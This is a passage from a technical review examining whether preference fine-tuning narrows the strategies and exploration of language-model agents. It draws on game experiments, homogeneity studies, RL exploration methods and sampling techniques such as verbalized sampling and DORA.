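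The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Entropy calculated directly from the frequencies in eight draws is too low on average, which makes the gap look larger. In the example above, a model at the 2.10-bit ceiling would score about 1.6 bits, and the narrow player would score about 0.4 instead of 0.67. Calculating the ceiling from accuracy averaged over many positions can make the gap look smaller, because the ceiling can come out too low. Take two positions with seven legal moves each, six of them optimal in the first and one in the second. A player who moves at random has an average accuracy of 0.5 and an entropy of 2.81 bits, but the formula with p = 0.5 in both positions gives a ceiling of only 2.29 bits.

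### Rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) comes closer to testing preference fine-tuning on actions. It compares the base model Llama 3.1 with Meta's chat version and with three versions from the Tulu 3 pipeline, which applies SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. It tests each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. Their answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even distribution as the base model's. When asked for lists of ten random numbers, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models used the eleven numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, but they avoided repeating a number within a list. Truly random lists most often contain three repeats, as the base model's did, while the tuned models' lists most often contained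 none. Judged only by how often each number appeared, these Tulu models would seem more random than the base model, even though each of their choices was easier to predict from the ones before it.

The models played the games against a program that could read their probabilities for the next move. In rock paper scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the most likely of seven hiding places. In either game, the model lost exactly when it made its most likely move, so its loss rate is an estimate of how predictable it was. The table shows the loss rates.

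| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33.3% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Base | 47.9% | 49.4% | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Tulu after SFT | 51.4% | 47.7% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| Tulu after DPO | 58.1% | 55.2% | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tulu after RLVR | 61.4% | 55.9% | 77.6% | 66.8% |

DPO made the model more predictable in all four columns, by 7 to 18 percentage points. SFT had a larger effect than DPO in hide-and-seek but little or none in rock paper scissors, and RLVR added at most about 3 points. These results, which measure moves instead of text, therefore support both the preference view and the data view. The Tulu versions share a chat format, so the format cannot explain the effect of DPO. The base model received a different prompt format, which may explain part of the difference between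 it and the SFT model.

West and Potts rank the models by wins minus losses, and the base model comes first in both games at both sizes. That score depends on more than predictability. In rock paper scissors at 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 6 points higher than the SFT model even though it lost slightly more often, because it won more rounds and tied fewer.

Rock and paper are different actions but hardly different ways of pursuing a goal. Each choice also took a single step, whereas an agent repairing the shopping-basket program chooses a method after reading code and test results. The games show that preference fine-tuning can narrow what a model does, but not that it would make an agent abandon a whole method of repair.

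### Choosing to randomize

An agent that can run code can call a random number generator instead of producing random choices itself, but it still has to recognize when randomness would help. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested this separately by giving models a ready-made random choice in every round and letting them use or ignore it.

In Yang's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each horse once. Both players choose a horse at the same time, and the faster horse earns its player a point. If your opponent picks at random from the remaining horses, each of your horses faces a random rival whatever order you use, so no plan gives you an advantage. When both players pick at random, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so random play is an equilibrium.

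Yang scored how closely the models followed the suggested random choices. With seven horses left, the odds that the model was using the suggestions were multiplied by 4.6 after a match and by 0.4 after a mismatch. Two weaker models rarely followed the suggestions, even when the prompt explained that random play was the equilibrium. Three stronger models followed them more often after this explanation, mainly against each other. Against weaker opponents, they used fixed plans that exploited the opponents' habits.

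Predictable play can therefore be a sensible choice, and low action entropy does not prove that a model has lost the ability to vary its actions. But if a model ignored the suggestions, the score cannot be used to distinguish a fixed plan from the model's own random choices, since both would match the suggestions equally rarely. Yang tested five tuned models from 2025 and no base models, so the results also cannot show whether fine-tuning affects the decision to randomize.

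### Choices that depend on what happened before

Tuning may change a model's choices only after an interaction has gone on for a while. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions, using records of 10,050 decisions people had made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated games. At each decision, they took the model's probabilities for the available options, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The models generated no text, so differences in wording could not affect the result.

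The base model's probabilities matched people's choices better than the tuned model's in 213 of 235 comparisons. In bargaining, the tuned models did better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but the base models led by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. The tuned models also predicted people's choices better in one-round games. The base models' overall advantage remained when both versions received the same plain-text prompt, which suggests that the chat format was not the cause.

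Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning narrows a model towards behaviour that raters approve of and away from other things people do, such as retaliation. Their measure cannot establish this, because they correlated the model's probabilities with human decisions, and a correlation doesn't measure how widely the probabilities range. A model whose probability of accepting varies only between 0.49 and 0.51 can correlate with people's choices as well as one that ranges from 0 to 1. Most of the tuned models had also gone through both supervised and preference fine-tuning, which makes the effect of preference fine-tuning hard to isolate. The change between the first round and later ones is still useful for designing experiments, because a test of single decisions could miss effects that depend on history.

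### Similar answers from different companies

Text can also be similar across models from different companies. If strategies were equally similar, many different agents could share the same weaknesses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, drew 50 responses per request from each, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. When two models answered the same request, the average embedding similarity between their responses was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

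For comparison, random pairs of responses had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs answered different requests, while answers to the same request share a topic even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the main threshold for calling responses alike. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after accounting for shared topics.

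Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model identify what time was compared to in each of 750 new metaphors. It was a river in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of a set of responses from the original study. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so models are less uniform in general than this example suggests.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and form. For each measure, they calculated

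N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where the three distances are between random responses, between different models' responses to the same prompt, and between one model's responses to the same prompt. N is 1 if two models differ no more than repeated runs of one model, and 0 if they differ as much as random responses. For embedding distance, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91. It was only 0.34 for a measure of shared phrases and about 0.1 for the way responses open. The models said similar things in different words.

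The trend over time also depended on the measure. From 2024 to 2026, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but distance rose by 9.6% on a measure that matches individual sentences.

Preference fine-tuning may contribute to the convergence in meaning. Qiu and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models at matching stages of training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, but the models became less alike in how they opened and closed responses and in their use of headings. The same institute developed both pipelines, so models from unrelated companies might not converge in the same way.

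### Different strategies from different companies

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma suggest that similar text does not guarantee similar strategies. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over repeated rounds, players can retaliate, forgive or exploit each other.

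In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in seven tournaments alongside programmed strategies. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their scores. Anthropic's Claude, which played in only one tournament, was the most willing to resume cooperation after a defection. The prompts were identical, but the researchers ran each tournament only once and used small models that are now old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

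Later experiments used newer models and asked them for complete strategies instead of single moves. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had each model write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and then turn them into computer programs. In a simulated population of 12 players, the more successful attitudes spread until one took over. When runs used the standard prompt and started with equal numbers of each attitude, aggression took over in 2% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

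In this condition, Google's other model has the same figure as the Anthropic and OpenAI models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has a different one. This does not fit well with Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion that the company behind a model was the strongest correlate of the outcome. Coding ability could also have affected the results, since each model programmed its own strategies.

A second study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), removed this problem by using a single model to program every model's strategies. Aggression took over in 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the six pairwise differences were statistically significant, but the test's sample was 500 simulations of the same strategies, so it did not account for how much the results would change if a model wrote a new set. Having another model reprogram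 about a tenth of the strategies raised DeepSeek's figure from 9% to 13%, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

This study also measured variety within each model by sorting its strategies by how often they cooperated. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3-Max scored zero because all 25 strategies within each attitude had the same cooperation rate. When the prompt described the dilemma as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, the score rose to 1.21 out of a maximum of about 2.3. The low score therefore depended on the prompt.

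Even a score of zero does not mean the strategies were identical. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, and grim trigger defects forever after the opponent defects once. The two behave identically against opponents that always cooperate or always defect, and differ only against an opponent that defects and later returns to cooperation.

The language of the prompt can also affect a model's strategy. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognize four standard strategies and applied the best classifier to games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Switching between English and Vietnamese sometimes changed the models' play as much as switching models did. A company's models may therefore not have one characteristic strategy across all settings.

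The findings on text and on cooperation are compatible, because models can all compare time to a river and still respond differently to a betrayal. But the studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't show how closely similarity in text tracks similarity in strategy. The differences in play also can't be attributed to preference fine-tuning, because the companies' models differ in pretraining data and much else.

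### A direct test on actions

A direct test would compare versions from one model family immediately before and after preference fine-tuning, scoring both on their actions. The Tulu comparison by West and Potts uses the right models, but in games with one simple choice per round. An agent version would give the same two models tasks that take many steps and have several known solutions. Both models would need the same tools, prompt format and temperature.

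Researchers would then sort the runs by what the agents did, ignoring their explanations. They would need to score success and variety separately, as in the formula for the entropy ceiling. Suppose the agent repairs the basket program in 60% of runs before DPO, using three valid methods equally often. After DPO it succeeds in 90% of runs, correcting the loop in 80% of runs and using each of the other two methods in 5%. The agent succeeds more often and still uses all three methods, but the entropy of its methods among successful runs has fallen from 1.58 to 0.61 bits.

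Researchers would need 59 runs of the same task to have a 95% chance of seeing a method that the agent uses 5% of the time. If they also measured the text of each run, they could check whether the tasks with the largest drop in text diversity also had the largest drop in strategic diversity. Only a strong relationship would justify using the many existing text studies as evidence about what agents do.

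## Whether tuned agents explore less

An agent explores when it chooses an action for what the action will reveal. In the shopping-basket repair, searching the version history doesn't fix the fault, but it may show that yesterday's change caused it. Narrowing could reduce exploration in two ways. Within a task, an agent may settle on its usual repair before finding out whether it fits. During training, an agent may never try some strategies, so the algorithm can't reward them.

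Researchers often study exploration with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which each option pays out at an unknown rate. Suppose option A has paid out in 6 of 10 tries and option B in 1 of 2. A is the better choice if the agent has one try left, but with 100 left, it can try B a few more times to see whether it pays better and still have most of its tries left. *CogBench* (2024) uses a two-option task of this kind to separate two forms of exploration. In directed exploration, the agent picks the option it knows less about. In random exploration, noise in its choices sometimes makes it pick the option that looks worse.

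Entropy measures randomness, so it can miss directed exploration. An agent that starts every run by searching the version history has zero entropy at that step, even though it is exploring.

### Rare strategies during training

Most reinforcement learning for language models updates the model on its own attempts. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) point out in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* that such training cannot directly reinforce a behaviour the model never produces. The chance that a strategy appears at least once in a group of attempts follows the same formula as pass@k for a single problem. With 16 attempts and a probability of 0.001 per attempt, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%.

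The RLHF optimum can make a strategy this rare. Suppose the reference model restores an old version in 5% of runs and corrects the loop in the rest, and 60% of raters prefer the corrected loop. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy restores the old version in about 0.09% of runs. The share of groups of 16 runs with at least one restored version would fall from 56% before preference fine-tuning to 1.4% at the optimum.

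A rare strategy that appears only once can still be strongly reinforced if every other attempt fails. In GRPO, one success among 16 attempts gets a credit of about +3.9. If the other 15 attempts also succeed, all 16 get zero credit and the rare strategy is not reinforced. Narrowing the range of strategies before reinforcement learning therefore does the most harm on problems that only the rare strategy can solve.

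The 1.6% figure applies to one problem, but a training set contains thousands. If the strategy suits 5,000 of them, one pass through the data produces about 80 examples, and what the model learns from one problem can carry over to others. Rewarding related behaviour, such as reading the version history, may also make the strategy more likely before the model first uses it. However, the 80 examples include failures, so if the strategy works only half the time, about 40 would be rewarded.

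How much a model explores during reinforcement learning also depends on its earlier training, in ways that benchmark scores may not reveal. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared SFT on an agent's actions alone with SFT on both its actions and the environment's responses. The resulting models had similar scores. But under the same GRPO training, the entropy of the 4-billion-parameter model trained on both kept rising late in the run, while the other model's entropy fell and only partly recovered. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that a varied set of training problems kept entropy higher than a set containing only mathematics. Both results support the view that training data affect exploration, but they concern token entropy, not the diversity of strategies.

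### Sampling strategies instead of tokens

Raising the temperature during training mostly varies the details of common strategies rather than finding rare ones. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, give the example of an agent that has to change a file's extension on a phone. The agent needed to open a menu beside the filename, but with ordinary sampling it tapped slightly different points on the filename itself.

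In strategy-guided exploration, the model writes a short strategy before each action. The method samples the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of the output at a lower one. During training, the model is sometimes also given a strategy that failed earlier on the same task, with any error message, and has to criticize it and propose another. At other times it is given a successful strategy and writes a new one inspired by it.

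Szot and colleagues tested strategy-guided exploration in phone apps, a simulated household, programming and tool calls, rewarding agents only for completing the task. On hard programming problems, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best competing reinforcement learning method succeeded on 64% of single attempts, while strategy-guided exploration succeeded on 73%. Two competing methods that rewarded unpredictable or novel outputs raised token entropy but did not exceed the starting model's 69%.

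The advantage carried over to new tasks. Compared with GRPO, success rose from 22% to 29% in programming, 22% to 37% in phone apps, 46% to 61% in household tasks and 49% to 67% in tool calling. Some of this gain may come from the error messages rather than greater variety. However, performance also fell when the researchers removed only the separate temperatures, so how the model sampled strategies mattered too.

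The programming experiments started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. This earlier tuning therefore had not prevented the model from reaching the additional solutions, though the study did not compare it with the corresponding base model. The method barely helped a 600-million-parameter model, which suggests that a model must be able to produce useful strategies before it can benefit from sampling more of them.

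Dilkes and colleagues added variety with fixed instructions. The model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem, five of them each with a different piece of advice, such as looking for symmetry. They also trained the model to reproduce the successful attempts without the advice. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on new problems was 5% higher in relative terms than with a standard variant of GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model did not improve. Before training, the instructions had not increased the number of problems this model could solve in 256 attempts, so the extra variety gave it little new to learn from.

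### Looking around before starting

Training for task success can also change how an agent behaves when it has time to explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. The agents had no task and could explore for up to 100 steps. The researchers measured each agent's coverage, the share it discovered from a list of important places, objects and possible actions.

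After GRPO training that rewarded only completed tasks, average coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B. Much of the drop came from the agents stopping early. Qwen2.5-7B explored for about 50 steps on average before this training and 9 steps after it. It discovered more per step after training, although early steps usually reveal more than later ones.

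In a second experiment, the agents explored, summarized what they found, and then attempted a task. The table shows average success rates with and without the exploration phase.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B, no exploration | Qwen2.5-7B, exploration first | Qwen3-4B, no exploration | Qwen3-4B, exploration first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
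| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both, alternating | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first did not help the agents trained only on tasks, but it did not help the agents with no further training either. Task training therefore failed to create an ability to use exploration rather than destroying an existing one, whereas a reward for coverage did create it. Even without an exploration phase, agents trained on both tasks and coverage did better than task-only agents, perhaps because they handled mistakes differently. In failed runs, task-only agents repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error, while agents trained on both repeated actions 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of errors.

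All the rewards in this study came from automatic checks, so it cannot show whether raters' preferences would discourage exploration in the same way. They might, if raters who compare finished runs favour an agent that goes straight to the answer.

### Several routes to one goal

Fu and colleagues trained agents to vary their actions without a separate exploration phase. In the same kind of simulated household, an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning took the same route in seven of eight runs when asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. The researchers then added a bonus for runs that differed from others in their group. The bonus had to vary between runs because GRPO would cancel one that every run shared. With the bonus, the agent's eight runs took three different routes, all successful.

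They also tested the agents on tasks with known alternative solutions. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under normal conditions, when the user ruled out certain locations, and when locations became unavailable.

| Agent | Normal conditions | Locations ruled out by the user | Locations unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| Trained for varied routes | 97.5% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

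Success fell slightly under normal conditions but rose by about 8 percentage points in each of the others. Testing only under normal conditions would therefore miss the disadvantage of narrow behaviour. Changing only the sampling had little effect on route diversity. Penalties for repeating tokens raised one measure of it from 0.086 to at most 0.090, while an agent trained for varied routes reached 0.132. The training again used automatic rewards, so the results show how an agent can benefit from having several strategies, but not whether preference fine-tuning removes them.

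### Changing preference optimization for coding agents

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, changed the preference objective itself. They added an entropy bonus with weight λ to the usual reward and KL penalty, much as Slocum and colleagues had done for text. The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) × exp(r(y)/(β+λ))

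When λ = 0, this is the usual RLHF optimum. A positive λ moves the odds between equally rewarded strategies closer to even. The researchers used β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, which makes the first exponent about 0.91. If the reference model corrects the loop 12 times as often as it uses the library function, and both repairs earn the same reward, the optimal odds fall from 12 to 1 to about 9.6 to 1. The theory therefore predicts only a modest gain for the rare repair.

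The training pairs consisted of whole runs by coding agents, with runs that passed unit tests preferred over runs that failed. The study therefore combines a preference objective with the kind of signal used in RLVR. Because all passing runs earn the same reward, the formula implies that ordinary DPO should keep the reference model's odds between successful strategies. Yu and colleagues describe this as failing to correct an existing collapse, which is a weaker claim than saying that DPO causes one.

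The agents attempted each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, ten times. Diversity was measured by comparing the runs using vectors from a language model. Average similarity was 0.9125 for ordinary DPO and 0.8635 with the entropy bonus. The runs were less alike with the bonus, but vectors of long transcripts cannot show whether the agents used different repairs. The comparison also leaves out the SFT model, so it does not show whether ordinary DPO reduced diversity.

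A 30-billion-parameter coding model solved 43.8% of issues on one attempt after SFT and 49.8% after DPO with the entropy bonus. Choosing the best of 16 runs raised the second figure to 57.7%. Ordinary DPO performed better than SFT but worse than DPO with the entropy bonus. If ordinary DPO did remove useful strategies, its other benefits outweighed the loss in this experiment. In a related test, raising the temperature did not produce the same improvement, and performance fell at temperatures above 0.9.

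### The closest tests of preference fine-tuning

No published experiment appears to have counted the strategies one model tries in long agent tasks as it goes from pretraining through SFT and preference fine-tuning. Work on bandit problems has mostly studied other kinds of training. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models often keep choosing the option that has given the highest reward so far, and that training them to imitate a standard exploration algorithm or with reinforcement learning improved their performance. The models' poor results may partly reflect their instructions, since in *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models that were not told to explore often settled early on a worse option.

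Two studies isolate a preference stage, although neither counts strategies. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave models pictures of a scene and a problem to solve with an everyday object, such as cutting tape with the edge of a key. A model could inspect objects and their parts before choosing one. The researchers started from instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models and applied SFT, DPO or both. The SFT examples demonstrated a systematic search and also supplied the preferred responses for DPO. The rejected responses were either ordinary attempts made without the hidden answers or deliberately misleading ones. The table gives the average number of different objects and parts each model inspected, and how often it chose the right part.

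| Further training | 4B: objects | 4B: parts | 4B: correct | 8B: objects | 8B: parts | 8B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 4.4 | 15.6% | 5.0 | 3.8 | 19.2% |
| SFT | 6.6 | 9.7 | 20.4% | 6.7 | 7.7 | 27.3% |
| DPO, ordinary rejected responses | 5.5 | 12.4 | 20.1% | 5.9 | 6.4 | 25.8% |
| DPO, misleading rejected responses | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24.0% | 4.3 | 2.5 | 26.1% |
| SFT, then DPO with misleading responses | 2.6 | 1.8 | 41.7% | 4.1 | 2.3 | 39.3% |

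DPO made the models inspect more or fewer parts depending on which responses the training data rejected, so a preference objective does not have one fixed effect on exploration. When DPO followed SFT, the models searched much more narrowly and their accuracy rose sharply.

The narrower search still missed the correct part more often. The 4B model inspected it in about 52% of tasks after SFT and 37% after DPO was added, calculated by combining the reported rates. When the final model answered wrongly, it had looked at the correct part only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for the SFT model, so it had become much better at using what it saw. Because the models ran at temperature zero, these numbers measure the breadth of search within one run, not the variety between runs.

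In the other study, *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) tested versions of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from every stage of training. The games were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Connect Four and Othello. Gumaan gave each version a transcript containing a failed move and a message about the failure, then asked for another move. A model that explores well should then be less likely to choose the failed move.

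The base model became more likely to choose it, by a factor of about 1.7 per token. SFT reduced this tendency slightly. DPO removed most of what remained, leaving an increase too small to distinguish from zero, and RLVR had little effect. In this respect, preference fine-tuning made the model more likely to try something new.

However, DPO did not teach the model to learn from failure. Gumaan also replaced the failure message with a neutral acknowledgment that the move had been received. After DPO, the model was more likely to repeat the move after the failure message than after the neutral one. The improvement came from a weaker tendency to copy text already in the transcript. Most of the test moves were also random errors or altered versions of correct moves, so they were not mistakes the model would usually make. In separate tests of eight small tuned models, a record of the failure generally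 made a model less likely to repeat mistakes that it was likely to make on its own.

### When tuning makes exploration possible

A base model may consider many strategies but be unable to carry them out. An agent learns nothing about the task from a badly formed tool call, for example. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that a small base model scored 0% on a test of function calling, while the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 84%.

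Tuning can therefore increase how often an agent completes a rare strategy successfully, even if the agent chooses that strategy less often. Suppose a base agent plans to restore an old version in 10% of runs but carries out the plan correctly in only 1% of those, so it completes the repair in 0.1% of all runs. If a tuned agent chooses the plan in only 2% of runs but carries it out correctly in 80% of those, it completes the repair in 1.6% of all runs. With 16 attempts per group, about 1.6% of the base agent's groups and 23% of the tuned agent's would contain at least one completed repair.

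Further training after imitation does not always narrow an agent's behaviour. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a coding agent that had learned by imitating another model explored more after reinforcement learning. On 100 software issues, it solved 18 that it had previously failed and failed one that it had previously solved. However, this training was not preference fine-tuning.

Adding exploration can hurt a model whose attempts already vary. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) trained the base and post-trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using an entropy-guided tree search to collect attempts. The post-trained model did about as well as it did with ordinary training, but the base model did clearly worse. The experiment was small, but the result makes sense if the base model's attempts already varied more than was useful.

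In tests by Ye and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model with extensive post-training, explored most thoroughly. It discovered 89.5% of the listed items on average, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4.1 and at most 30.9% for the smaller open models. Its notes also raised the success rate of a fixed Qwen3-4B agent by 8.6 percentage points. These results show that a heavily tuned model can search an unfamiliar environment well, but they don't show what post-training contributed, because the tests included no base version of Claude.

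Such a search needs little randomness. An agent can check every room in a fixed order and find most of what is there in a single run. Repeating the run helps less, because an agent that always follows the same order will keep missing the same things.

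## Whether lost strategies can be recovered

If a tuned agent corrects the loop in every run of the shopping-basket repair, it may have lost the other repairs or may just rarely use them. The difference matters because if a different prompt can bring a strategy back, the agent still has that ability. A user could trigger it, deliberately or by accident, even though ordinary runs would not show it.

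In intermediate cases, a strategy might appear only once in a thousand runs, only when the prompt names it, or only after a little more training. As explained earlier, the RLHF optimum makes strategies rare rather than deleting them.

Tuned models can produce many rhymes that they rarely use. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 tuned models write 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the pairs counted. Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words. The study included no base models, so it cannot show that tuning made the other rhymes rare. The comparison with agents is also limited, because a rare repair can take a long series of correct steps, while a rare rhyme takes only a few tokens.

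### Raising the temperature

If one token decides between two repairs, a higher temperature makes the agent choose the rarer repair more often, but it also makes errors more likely at every other token. Suppose the rarer repair is restoring an old version, and the agent starts it in 2% of runs. If each run takes 200 tokens and each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the run, the agent completes this repair in about 1.6% of runs. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the share of runs that start the repair to 7%. If it also raises the risk per token to 1%, only 13% of runs avoid such an error, and the agent completes the repair in 0.9% of runs, down from 1.6%.

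Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, describe the same problem for agents in text games. Extra randomness may change only the wording of a command and not the resulting action, or it may produce a command the game can't interpret. In TextWorld, where an agent follows recipes by finding and preparing ingredients, Mistral Small 22B scored 60% at temperature 0, 40% at 0.7 and 6% at 1. The two smaller models tested also did best at temperature 0.

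Raising the temperature worked better when each action was a single short choice. In a bandit task with five buttons, Llama-3.1 8B chose the best button 13% of the time at temperature 1 and 68% at 1.5. At the lower temperature, it usually settled early on a worse button.

Discarding improbable tokens, as top-p sampling does, only partly solves the problem. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model ranks valid next tokens above invalid ones. They made a model continue a text from each of many candidate tokens, then had a judge model decide whether the finished text made sense. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so a strict cutoff removed many valid tokens and a loose one admitted invalid ones. This trade-off worsened over the three successive tokens they examined, and larger models did only slightly better.

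They also prove that such losses compound over a long text. If a cutoff removes a quarter of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about 6% of the valid texts remain reachable. That figure overstates the risk to strategies, because a repair remains available as long as the model can still produce one working version of it.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling to counter the narrowing that they trace to raters' preference for typical text. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The prompt can also ask for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level with ordinary prompts.

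The most useful test measured the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed near 30% at both stages. Verbalized sampling therefore removed the additional loss from DPO, which suggests that DPO had mainly changed the model's default behavior. About a third of the base model's diversity was still missing with verbalized sampling.

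The comparison is slightly uneven because a model that writes five poems in one response has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. Asking for a list may also matter more than asking for probabilities. People rated the difference between pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the model listed several jokes and 3.01 when it added probabilities. Probabilities made more difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from verbalized sampling on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for a plain list and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

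In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured outcomes instead of text. One model tried to persuade another, which was playing a person, to donate to a charity. With verbalized sampling, donations were distributed more like those of real participants, and the simulated people resisted or changed their minds more often. This is better evidence of varied behaviour than a set of poems, but it does not show whether the models behaved that way before tuning.

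A model may be able to list the options and still fail to choose randomly among them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), earlier work found that this kind of collapse grew at every stage of post-training, although the same models could describe the correct distribution in a single answer. An agent developer could therefore have the model list possible repairs and use ordinary software to pick one at random.

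### Ranking whole actions

DORA, the method Gurjar and colleagues developed, applies this idea to agents without changing their weights. At each step, the model decides whether to explore. If it does, it lists 20 possible actions in one response, and the software removes any that the agent has already tried in the same situation. DORA scores the rest by

score = 0.8 × M − 0.2 × V

where M is the mean log-probability of the action's tokens and V is the variance of those log-probabilities, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The second term penalizes actions that contain a few very unlikely tokens, which are often malformed. DORA then draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The model chooses λ, which controls how strongly DORA favours high scores. If two actions score 0.8 and 0.3, the odds between them are 2.7 to 1 at λ = 2 and 148 to 1 at λ = 10.

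In TextWorld, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 45.5% with DORA and 31.43% with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting. Llama-3.1 8B also visited more than twice as many different states with DORA as with other prompting methods. With DORA, it repeated an action in the same situation 185 times, compared with more than 600 times with each of the other methods. These results are measures of actions and their consequences, so a change in wording can't explain them.

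Variety alone did not produce the gain. Llama did worse with a random pick from the same list of candidates than with an ordinary prompt. Many of the unused actions were bad, and the agent benefited only when it could tell which were worth trying.

DORA also had limits. With Llama-3.1 8B, ReAct did better than DORA in two of the five sets of games. In simulated household tasks, DORA scored 2.78% with each of the three smaller models, or one success in 36 attempts. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. More importantly, the study didn't compare base and tuned versions of the same model. It shows that agents can carry out useful actions they normally neglect, but not that tuning caused the neglect.

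### Training that keeps more options

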